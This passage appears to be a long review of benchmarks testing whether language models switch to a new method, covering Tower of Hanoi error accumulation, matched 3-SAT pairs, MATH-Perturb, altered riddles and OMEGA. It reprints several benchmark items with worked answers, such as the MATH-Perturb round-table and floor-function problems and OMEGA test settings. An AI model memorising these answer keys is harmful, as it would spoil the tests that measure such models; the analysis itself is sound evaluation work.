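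Shojaee and colleagues also had evidence for this. When they put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They considered this a serious limitation, since following a procedure should be easier than finding one. For a test of changing method, however, it means the failures came from carrying out the method. Their second example, Checker Jumping, is weaker evidence because the algorithm they supplied was a trial-and-error search, so the models still had to find the right moves themselves.

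To test whether chance was responsible, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. It still failed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky choices of unlikely tokens, but the most likely token can also be wrong, so errors can still accumulate. With the usual randomness, the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and essentially none with nine. If accuracy follows p^L, 18.2% at eight disks implies about 3.3% at nine. A model with that success rate would have a 43% chance of solving none in 25 attempts, so the apparent collapse between eight and nine disks needs no special explanation.

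The shorter puzzles support the Apple researchers' case better. Models were already failing Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. To succeed only 5% of the time over 24 moves, a model would have to get about one move in eight wrong, yet the same models could write dozens of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Slips in writing can't plausibly explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues made a similar comparison with River Crossing and suggested that the models' training data contained fewer large examples of that puzzle.

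The argument continued for weeks. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, linked to a rebuttal of the critics and compared the original study to the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* asked for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position reached so far. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks, which the study attributed partly to limits of the model's reasoning. But asking for the list in pieces doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right, so the p^L problem remains. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth, which does look like a failure to plan.

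Raju and Netrapalli tested the accumulation of errors more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle and gave them a simple rule for choosing the disk at each move. They also relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still fell sharply as c grew, roughly as their formula predicts. Because the models were given the rule, the decline can't come from failing to discover it. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so the fit doesn't prove that accumulated errors are the cause. The researchers disclose that one of them also works for Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.

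### A million correct moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to complete a 20-disk puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return one move and the new position. The system discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, and collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other.

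Voting greatly improves the chance of finishing a puzzle that takes a million moves. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues found, a single attempt at each move has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Their formula, which treats the votes as independent, gives the following results.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance of a perfect solution |
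| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The votes weren't completely independent, since a few moves were unusually difficult and one took 18 rounds. The system still finished without an error, which showed that a language model can complete a long solution if something outside the model divides up the work and corrects mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately didn't test whether the model could find the strategy.

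Other researchers have also tried to separate the causes of errors in long solutions. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asks for the position after each move, so testers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the pieces. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) found that its trained models did worse on larger towers than on larger versions of its other tasks, and noted that only the tower's output grows exponentially. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose models include GPT-5 Pro, still treats the puzzle as a clean test of long-range reasoning. That seems too generous if the score depends on a list of moves that roughly doubles in length with each added disk.

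Neither side of the 2025 dispute could have used the Tower of Hanoi to show whether a model can change method, because the familiar method works at every size and no other method shortens the required list of moves.

### Asking for one move

To make the Tower of Hanoi into a test of changing method, a tester can ask which disk moves at step k of the shortest solution. The answer is a single number, even when the full solution would take more than a lifetime to write.

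Disk 1, the smallest, moves on every odd-numbered step, and the even-numbered steps form the shortest solution for the remaining disks. A solver can therefore find which disk moves at step k by halving k until it is odd, counting the halvings, and adding one. For step 12, two halvings give 6 and then 3, so disk 3 moves. The number of halvings also equals the number of zeros at the end of k in binary, which is two for 12 (1100).

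The same rule works at step 3,298,534,883,328. This number is 3·2^40, so halving it 40 times gives 3, and disk 41 moves. The tower must have at least 42 disks to have that many steps. Listing the moves would take trillions of lines, while the halvings fit easily within a normal token limit. A tester should print the number in full, because writing it as 3·2^40 would reveal the answer.

Half of all steps move disk 1, so if the tester picks steps at random, a model that always answers "1" will be right about half the time, however tall the tower. The tester can prevent this by first choosing a disk, with every disk from 1 to 50 equally likely, and then picking a step that moves it. A model that always gives the same answer will then be right only 2% of the time. This method also makes odd step numbers rare. They require almost no work, however large they are, because the last digit alone shows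 that the step is odd and therefore moves disk 1.

The formula is public, which is a harder problem to fix. Raju and Netrapalli put it in their prompts, and it may be in a model's training data. A correct answer at step 3·2^40 is good evidence that the model didn't list the moves, but the model could have recalled the formula instead of deriving it.

### Keeping only the remainder

The letter-counting answer for n = 60 has 29 digits, but a tester can ask for only the last three, which are its remainder after division by 1,000. The solver can find them in a few short steps:

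- 3^10 ends in 049.
- 3^20 ends in 401, because 49² = 2,401.
- 3^40 ends in 801, because 401² = 160,801.
- 3^60 ends in 201, because 801 × 401 = 321,201.

Subtracting 3 leaves 198.

Asking for the remainder after division by 1,000 adds a second skill, so a model might find the formula and still fail because it handles remainders badly. The small items must therefore require remainders too. At n = 5 the answer is 240, which is already below 1,000, so a model can ignore the remainder step. A better small item is n = 7, where the answer is 2,184, the remainder is 184, and a solver can still work through all 33 cases.

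Even then, the larger size demands more arithmetic. At n = 7 the solver can calculate the whole number and drop the first digit, but at n = 500 it has to take remainders along the way or handle hundreds of digits. A sensible check is to ask separately for the remainder of 3^500. If a model gets that wrong, its failure on the full problem is little evidence of whether it found the formula.

Remainders can also repeat. The last three digits of 3^n repeat every time n increases by 100, so the answer is 198 at n = 60, 160 and 260, and 998 at n = 100, 200 and 500. A tester who used only multiples of 100 would unknowingly write several items with the same answer.

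### Answers that need no solving

The guess rate, g, is the share of items that a model can answer correctly without solving them. A model that solves a share s of the items and guesses the rest has an expected score of s + (1 − s)g. On yes-or-no questions, where g = 50%, a model that scores 60% has solved only about 20% of the items. With three-digit answers spread evenly from 0 to 999, guessing adds at most a tenth of a percentage point.

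However, guessing can be easier than the number of possible answers suggests. Because of the cycle, 3^n − 3 leaves only 100 different remainders, which raises the guess rate from 0.1% to 1% for a model that recognises the possible values. Guessing can be much easier still for matrix rank, which OMEGA also tests. A large square matrix of random numbers almost always has the highest possible rank, so a model can answer with the matrix's width. Before using any item type, a tester should find out how well a program would score by always giving the most common answer at each size.

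Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) encountered this problem in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, which used a test with yes-or-no answers. In a satisfiability problem, the solver must decide whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition is met. In 3-SAT, each condition lists three possibilities, such as "x is true, y is false or z is true", and at least one must hold. Nearly all random 3-SAT problems have a solution when there are few conditions per variable, but nearly all large ones have none when there are more than about 4.26.

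Zhang and colleagues first tested problems with 75 variables. Most models scored close to 100% when there were 3.5 conditions per variable and close to zero when there were five or more. These models strongly tended to answer "satisfiable" whatever the problem, so their accuracy looked excellent at the lower ratio, where that answer was nearly always right.

### Matched pairs with a fixed answer

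The researchers then varied the number of variables from 5 to 140, using 70 problems at each size. All the problems were unsatisfiable, although random problems with so few conditions per variable usually have a solution. Accuracy fell as the number of variables grew, with sharp drops from 25 onwards. Reasoning models did better than the others. A program that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100% on this test. This may have helped o1, the model tested up to 140 variables, because it had given that answer more often than most of the other models in the first experiment.

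Zhang and colleagues made a satisfiable partner for each problem so that a model would gain no advantage by favouring one answer. They changed a single condition, for instance by replacing "x is true" with "x is false", and checked with a conventional solver that the answer had changed. A model gets credit only if it classifies both problems correctly. Always giving the same answer therefore scores zero instead of 50%, and tossing a coin scores 25%.

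Under this scoring, models without extended reasoning typically fell below 20% at 25 or more variables, even though their ordinary accuracy was around 50%. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables. It scored 35% in an extra run at 50 variables, but that figure is unreliable because only about a fifth of the attempts finished in time. The study came out in July 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its scores don't measure what the models of late 2026 can do.

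The answer format was also not completely fixed. The prompt required the model to report the number of decision points and backtracking steps and, if the problem was satisfiable, the value of every variable. A full response therefore grew with the problem, although the pair score used only the yes-or-no part. The question also grew, from about 20 conditions with 5 variables to about 500 conditions with 140 variables, so even with a fixed-length answer the model would have had more to read and keep track of.

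Failure on large 3-SAT problems doesn't show that a model failed to switch to a better method, either. No known method is quick on every large 3-SAT problem, so there may be no alternative within the budget. The easier version, 2-SAT, is more useful here because each condition has only two possibilities and a quick method exists. The condition "x is true or y is true" means that if x is false, y must be true. A solver can follow chains of such consequences. The problem has no solution exactly when, for some variable, assuming it is true forces it to be false and assuming it is false forces it to be true.

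Zhang and colleagues tested matched 2-SAT pairs with up to 50 variables. Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely beyond 10 variables, while GPT-5 remained highly consistent. Fifty variables allow about 10^15 combinations of values, so GPT-5 can't have checked them all. It may have followed chains of consequences, or tried a few values and corrected them when they clashed, which often works at this size.

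## Rewriting known problems so that the old solution no longer applies

A familiar method can also stop working when the problem stays the same size. Huang and colleagues built the benchmark MATH-Perturb by changing a few words or symbols in problems from MATH, a widely used collection of American high school competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They used only level-5 problems because leading models could already solve more than 90% of MATH.

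Each of the 279 problems has a simple perturbation, which the original method still solves, and a hard perturbation, which it doesn't. Most of the simple versions only change the numbers. The hard versions vary more. For example, they may raise the degree of a polynomial, remove a symmetry or make a number too large for checking every possibility.

Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote the new versions. They had to change as little of the text as possible, and the new answer had to differ from the old one, so that a memorized answer would be wrong. A second student checked each answer independently. Huang and colleagues also rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the official one, and confirmed the official answers. The models had to work without code, because a short program that tries every possibility can solve many of the problems.

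### How closely the new versions resemble the old

A rewritten problem that looked nothing like the original would not prompt a model to use the old solution, so Huang and colleagues measured the resemblance in two ways. First, they calculated the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, and divided it by the length of the original so that long and short problems were comparable. Second, they compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the content of a text and which are similar for texts about similar things.

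They then used each new version as a search query and ranked all 279 originals by how similar their embeddings were to the query's. A query scored 1 if its own original came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The average was 0.995 for the simple versions and 0.986 for the hard ones. Since every miss lowers the total score by at least half a point, the search missed the right original for at most three of the simple versions and at most eight of the hard ones.

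This test is easy to pass, because the 279 problems cover seven subjects and few are about any one situation, such as people sitting around a table. Passing it does show that a model that retrieves solutions by resemblance would probably retrieve the old one. But neither measure depends on the mathematics. The students had to judge whether the old method really fails, and two of the published examples show how hard that is.

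### Two rewritten problems

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of these choices are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

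In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the solver has to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but now with the second presenter in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three presenters in order. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so there are 20 favourable cases and the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

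Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that all three people must sit consecutively, but it treated this as the only condition and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues call such errors memorization, meaning the model carries over an assumption or technique from the original without checking that it still holds. When they ran the problem 20 times, the model got it right 10 times, and they attributed only three of the 10 mistakes to memorization. A student who had never seen the original might also overlook the order of the presenters, so the answer 1/12 doesn't prove that the model was remembering anything.

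Here too, a solver can reuse the old solution by multiplying its 1/12 by 1/3, the chance that the person in the middle presents second. As with addition in base 9, it is debatable whether this is a new method or the old one with an extra step.

The other example uses the floor function ⌊x⌋, which rounds x down to a whole number. The original problem is to find all integers n that satisfy ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2. If n is even, the left side is 0. If n is odd, with n = 2m + 1, the left side is m. So m must be 2, and the only solution is n = 5.

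The hard version replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 inside the second floor with 3, and asks for the smallest integer n that works. A solver can now split the integers by their remainder after division by 3:

| Form of n | Left side | Values of n that give 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3k | 0 | None |
| 3k + 1 | ⌊(6k + 1)/9⌋ | 10 and 13 |
| 3k + 2 | ⌊(12k + 4)/9⌋ | None |

The answer is 10. In 20 runs, o1-mini got this right 75% of the time. In every wrong run, it did the mathematics correctly and then answered "10 and 13", which is what the original question would have asked for.

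Huang and colleagues count this as memorization too, which is a plausible explanation. But the model solved the equation and then answered the wrong question, rather than using a method that no longer worked. The item also doesn't require much change of method, because the original solution already split the integers by remainder, and the new one only needs three cases instead of two. A solver can also notice that no negative number works, then try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and reach 10 almost at once.

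### Scores on the three versions

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The table lists five of the models and the percentage of problems each one solved.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
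| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 |

Every model did worst on the hard versions. The 16.49-point drop the study reports for o1-mini is the gap between its scores on the simple and hard versions, or 46 of the 279 problems.

The simple versions worked well for their purpose of exposing remembered answers. MATH has one part for training models and another for testing them. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 7% of their simple versions. It solved 5% of the originals from the testing part. Most of its success on the training problems therefore seems to have come from memory. The o1-mini model scored about the same on both parts and no lower on the simple versions, so remembered answers can't explain much of its performance.

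### What the wrong answers had in common

To find out why models failed, Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model got the hard version wrong but had solved the original, the simple version or both. There were 56 such problems for o1-mini and 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ordinary errors, such as arithmetic slips, missed cases or gaps in knowledge, were more common in weaker models. Other errors looked like memorization. From reading 20 errors, the researchers estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

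If Huang and colleagues read 20 errors for each model, those percentages stand for eight errors by o1-mini and five by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The usual 95% confidence intervals would then run from about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from about 11% to 47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which overlap too much to show which model was more prone to memorization. Classifying an error as memorization is also subjective, since Huang and colleagues say that memorization often occurs alongside other mistakes, and the floor-function example shows that the category includes errors in which the model had found a working method.

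Even if the estimate is correct, memorization explains less than half of the errors. If 40% holds for all 56 of o1-mini's problems, memorization caused it to fail about 22 of them, which lowered its score by about eight percentage points.

A more objective measure is how often a wrong answer to the hard version was the correct answer to the original. This was true of nine of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers and 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171. The count misses cases such as "10 and 13", where the original answer was 5, and may include a few coincidences. When Huang and colleagues compared the full responses, they found only one case, from the small model Gemma 2 9B, in which a model repeated its response to the original problem word for word. So when memorization caused an error, the model had usually ignored or misread what had changed rather than recited its old solution.

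### Putting the old solution in the prompt

Huang and colleagues also tried giving each model the original problem and its solution before asking for the new version. This resembles Luchins's practice problems, with a single worked example in place of a series. On the simple versions, where the old solution still applies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58% to 83%. On the hard versions, the example helped with some problems and did harm on others:

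| Model | Solved without the example | Newly solved with it | Newly failed with it | Solved with the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 219 | 24 | 24 | 219 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 218 | 20 | 17 | 221 |
| GPT-4o | 110 | 41 | 31 | 120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 | 57 | 27 | 138 |

In the study's interpretation, the old solution supplies useful mathematics but also misleads models that don't detect the difference between the problems. Both effects are plausible, and for o1-mini they appear to cancel out exactly.

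However, some answers would have changed even without the example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the round-table problem right in half of its runs with no example, so two runs of that problem would disagree half the time. The twenty-four changes in each direction for o1-mini might also be random variation, with the example having no effect. Running every hard problem twice without an example would have shown how many of the changes were due to chance. Until someone does that, it is better to treat the number of newly failed problems as an upper limit on how often the example misled a model.

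In a more informative control, the researchers gave 15 of the models a random example from the same subject instead of the matching one. The table shows how much better models did with the matching example.

| Model | Advantage on simple versions | Advantage on hard versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.8 points | 8.6 points |

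The old solution helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than half as much on the hard versions as on the simple ones, which is some evidence that the students' edits limited its use. It still helped more than a random example did, so these models gained more from the old solution than they lost by following it too closely. We can infer little about o1-mini from this comparison, because it had almost no room to improve on the simple versions.

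### Are the hard versions just harder?

The main objection to MATH-Perturb is that its hard versions may simply be more difficult mathematics. Huang and colleagues' instructions for a hard perturbation require harder problem-solving skills as well as a new method, and the team takes the lower scores as a sign that the hard set is more difficult. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also says these edits make the problems more complex to solve.

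Greater difficulty can lower scores by a similar amount. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, and scores fell by an average of 21.73% of their original value. Even GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking did worse. By the same measure, o1-mini's score fell 17.4% from the simple to the hard versions of MATH-Perturb. The comparison is loose because the problems and models differ, and some of the *RIDE* rewrites may also have required a new method. Still, a drop of this size is not enough to show that a model kept using an old method.

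If a model solves the simple versions, then new numbers, a new answer and slightly altered wording can't explain its failures on the hard versions. But the simple versions are no more difficult than the originals, so they can't show whether a model fails the hard versions because they are more difficult or because they require a new method. Separating these two causes would take control problems that are harder than the originals but that the old method still solves.

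Problems that are harder for people aren't always harder for models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version of 20 problems but failed both easier versions of each. Huang and colleagues attribute such cases to the students misjudging what is difficult for models, though random variation between runs probably contributed too.

The content of the wrong answers is the better evidence for memorization. A general increase in difficulty should produce many different mistakes, and it wouldn't explain why o1-mini kept listing every solution when asked for the smallest. But this evidence covers only a minority of the errors. I think MATH-Perturb shows that models from 2024 sometimes applied assumptions from the original problems to the rewritten ones, but not how much of the drop in scores this caused.

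It also doesn't show whether current models do the same. MATH-Perturb scores for the leading models of 2026 don't appear to be public. The notes to Huang and colleagues' leaderboard mention DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which all date from early 2025. The original problems have become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which uses a selection of problems from the same collection, with 96.40% in January 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. Newer models would probably do much better on the hard versions too, but those versions may now be in their training data.

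### Riddles with the trick taken out

Making the new version easier than the old one can avoid the difficulty objection. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. They call such a question a "riddle riddle" because it looks like a riddle but needs only a literal answer.

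The "unpuzzles" of 2025 worked similarly, but this study tested newer models and compared them with people. The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. Each model answered every question ten times in separate conversations, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults recruited through Princeton University each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

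| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The table gives each model's raw share of correct answers. The study also reports estimates that account for differences between riddles, which put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 30.1% on the altered riddles.

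People found the altered riddles much easier than the genuine ones, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores. The models' explanations suggest that they erred out of habit, since in 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles they had looked for a trick that was no longer there.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model remembered the riddles, by giving it the first 40% of each riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Across the models, the better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. This result links the errors to specific remembered riddles, a link that the error analysis for MATH-Perturb couldn't establish. But remembering a riddle doesn't make the error inevitable,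 since Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and got most of the altered versions right.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. Most of the participants didn't know the riddles, and the researchers excluded answers from those who did. So, unlike the models, most of the people had no familiar answer to set aside. Fascendini and colleagues may be right to conclude that people choose their approach more flexibly, but a closer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart.

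Sorting the answers into "inventive" and "literal" was also difficult. One riddle gives a sentence about a railroad crossing and asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks for a spelling without any T's, and the official answer is no, because "that" contains a T. The study classes this answer as literal, even though it relies on the same trick as the original. The researchers also found that some questions had more than one reasonable answer, and the scores in the table include these alternatives as correct answers. Under stricter marking, people's score on the genuine riddles falls to 36.7%, but the overall pattern is the same.

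The biggest limitation is that the results only show how these models respond when they answer quickly. The researchers report that no model used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for only one sentence of explanation. A model that had time to reread the question might well notice that the cowboy leaves on Monday.

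## Generating matched training and test problems by program

MATH-Perturb could alter problems so that a chosen method failed, but its makers had to guess how much practice each model had had with that method. In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues provide the practice themselves by training a model on problems that one method solves, then testing it on similar problems that should require another. Most of these problems come from problem templates, programs that generate many problems of one kind, with their answers, from chosen parameters.

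OMEGA has about 40 templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. One of them asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 1,290 and 64,715. Subtracting 1,290 fifty times from 64,715 leaves 215, which divides 1,290 exactly, so the answer is 215. The program can pick new numbers as often as the tester likes.

Each template also has a complexity measure, which is what this reference calls a scale parameter. Sun and colleagues divide it into levels:

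| Template | What the level sets | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest common divisor | Digits in the numbers | 4–7 | 10–12 | 15–20 | 25–30 |
| Matrix rank | Rows | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Polynomial roots | Degree | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Letters in boxes | Letters | 4–6 | 6–8 | 9–10 | 12 |
| Circle constructions | Statements in the problem | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

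The programs also work out the answers. For counting problems they go through every possibility, for problems about crossing graphs they search a grid of points, and for some geometry problems they use image-analysis software to count the polygons in a figure. This makes it easy to produce thousands of problems, but a mistake in a program would affect every problem it produces.

### Three kinds of generalization

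Sun and colleagues took their three categories from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who distinguished between exploring a familiar set of ideas, combining ideas, and changing the rules that define the set.

To test exploratory generalization, they train the model on problems up to a cutoff difficulty level and test it on harder ones from the same template. In their example, the model practises counting the rectangles inside an octagon and is then tested on a 12-sided figure. The method it practised still works, so these problems can serve as control items. They set the cutoff so that the untrained model solves fewer than half of the training problems, which leaves room for improvement. The untrained model must still solve some of them, because reinforcement learning needs correct answers to reward.

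Compositional generalization means combining two skills that the model practised separately. One example combines greatest common divisors with polynomial roots by asking for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

OMEGA has seven tests of transformative generalization, which it calls settings. Sun and colleagues designed them by three rules: the practice and test problems must belong to the same family, the practised method must fail or become impractically laborious on the test problems, and the practice problems must be hard enough that the model really learns the method.

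### Why training makes the familiar method known

Sun and colleagues generated the training problems themselves, so they know exactly what the model was trained on. Each training set had 1,000 problems at levels 1 and 2, usually from a single template designed around one solution strategy. They could also check that the training had worked by testing the model on 100 new problems of the same kind.

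The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. During training, it made 64 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 6,336 tokens per attempt.

The model's practice problems are known, and they give good grounds for inferring its familiar method, but they don't prove it. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics before the experiment, and *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the earlier training data may have included problems like OMEGA's. The reward also depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, so the model could have learned a different method from the one the designers intended. OMEGA lists a "tactic learned" for most of the practice problems, but that is what the designers expected the model to learn.

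### What the training changed

The practised skills improved, often by a lot. Sun and colleagues give average gains of 38 percentage points on new problems at the trained levels and 19 points on the harder exploratory problems. The averages hide large differences:

| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles, trained levels | 30% | 91% |
| Logic puzzles, level 3 | 30% | 83% |
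| Diagonals in rotated polygons, trained levels | 13% | 69% |
| Greatest common divisor, level 3 | 6% | 10% |
| Matrix rank, transformative test | About 70% | About 40% |

More training at higher levels didn't always help. Accuracy on level-5 greatest common divisors stayed at 3% after training on levels 1 to 4. Combining skills was also difficult. Gains on the compositional tests were typically below six points even when both separate skills had improved.

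The transformative scores were the lowest. Before training, the model usually solved fewer than 20% of these problems, and afterwards it solved few or none in most settings. One exception was the chain of circles (Setting 7), where the 10-point gain came from the old method. The other was matrix rank, where training raised accuracy on ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative ones by 30. Sun and colleagues take this to suggest that reinforcement learning can entrench a poor approach when the model should look for alternatives.

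That may be right, but the transformative tests had only 20 to 50 problems each, so a 10-point rise means two to five more problems solved, and a 30-point fall means six to 15 fewer. Sun and colleagues averaged each score over the last five of 200 checks during training, which smooths out some of the variation. They give no error bars because a single training run took about 12 hours on 32 high-end processors.

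Practising matrix rank in particular may also not have caused the 30-point fall. One compositional test required the model to count the matrices with a given rank. Training on matrix rank and a related counting skill raised its accuracy from 30% to 38%. When Sun and colleagues instead trained the model on linear equations and greatest common divisors, its accuracy on the same test fell from 30% to 12%, so practice on unrelated problems can also lower accuracy. To show that the practised method caused the 30-point fall, a tester would need to train another copy of the model on something unrelated and find that its score falls less.

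Small gains need similarly careful interpretation. Sun and colleagues mention *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study in which Qwen models gained more than 10 points even when rewards were random or incorrect.

### Does the practised method fail on the seven tests?

The low transformative scores are evidence about changing method only if the old method stops working. The answer format should also stay the same, because a model might otherwise fail by giving the kind of answer it learned to give in training. The table shows both checks for the examples that Sun and colleagues published.

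| Setting | Practised method | Does it fail on the test example? | Is the answer format unchanged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Matrix rank | Row elimination | No | Yes, but the answer is always 2 |
| 2. Crossing graphs | Case analysis | Yes, within the training budget | Yes, a count |
| 3. Polynomial roots | Testing fractions | Yes | No, a fraction becomes an expression with roots |
| 4. Counting words | Case analysis | Only at large sizes | Only if the test gives n a value |
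| 5. Integration | Expand and integrate | No | Yes, a formula |
| 6. Blocked grid | Counting paths | No | Yes, a count |
| 7. Circles | Step-by-step construction | No | Yes, a length |

Only the crossing graphs clearly pass both checks. The word-counting problem, whose answer is 3^n − 3, also passes if the tester chooses a large enough n.

#### Matrix rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of rows that remain after removing every row that is a combination of others. The practised method is elimination, which subtracts multiples of rows from one another until the redundant ones become zero. The test matrix has a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number, and a 0 everywhere else. At n = 4 it looks like this:

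| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The solver is meant to notice that the matrix is a sum of two very simple ones, but elimination also works, and is even easier here than on the practice problems. Subtracting row 1 from row 3 and row 2 from row 4 leaves two rows of zeros, so the rank is 2. The same happens at every larger size, so if the test varied only n, a model could score 100% by always answering "2".

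The training problems may explain some of the 30-point fall. Sun and colleagues print two 4-by-4 training matrices, and both have rank 3. A 4-by-4 matrix of random numbers almost always has rank 4, so the program seems designed to make some matrices fall just short of full rank. A model trained on many of these might learn to give answers close to the matrix's width, and would then do worse when the correct answer is 2. This is speculation from two examples, but a tester could check it by looking at the trained model's wrong answers.

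#### Crossing graphs

In Setting 2, the practice problems ask how many times two graphs cross. The test problem asks the same about two graphs that zigzag inside a unit square. One runs between the bottom and the top 16 times, and the other runs between the left and right sides 24 times. Every vertical run crosses every horizontal run, which gives 16 × 24 = 384 crossings. One pair of runs crosses twice near the top right corner, so the answer is 385.

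The practised method splits the problem into cases and finds the crossings in each. At 100 tokens per pair, the 384 pairs of runs would take 38,400 tokens, about six times the limit during training. The problem is therefore a good forced-change item for the trained model, although a commercial model with a 128,000-token budget might be able to work through all the cases.

The two crossings in the corner are only about 0.0002 apart. A model that finds the shortcut but misses the second crossing will answer 384 and get no credit, even though it has changed method. A program that searches for crossings on a coarse grid could make the same mistake. The problem also comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high school competition, so it may be in some models' training data.

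#### Polynomial roots

The equation in Setting 3, x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, does defeat the practised method, but the substitution x = t − 2/t solves it. The table shows why, by giving the coefficient of each power of t after expanding the three terms:

| | t⁵ | t³ | t | 1/t | 1/t³ | 1/t⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x⁵ | 1 | −10 | 40 | −80 | 80 | −32 |
| 10x³ | 0 | 10 | −60 | 120 | −80 | 0 |
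| 20x | 0 | 0 | 20 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −32 |

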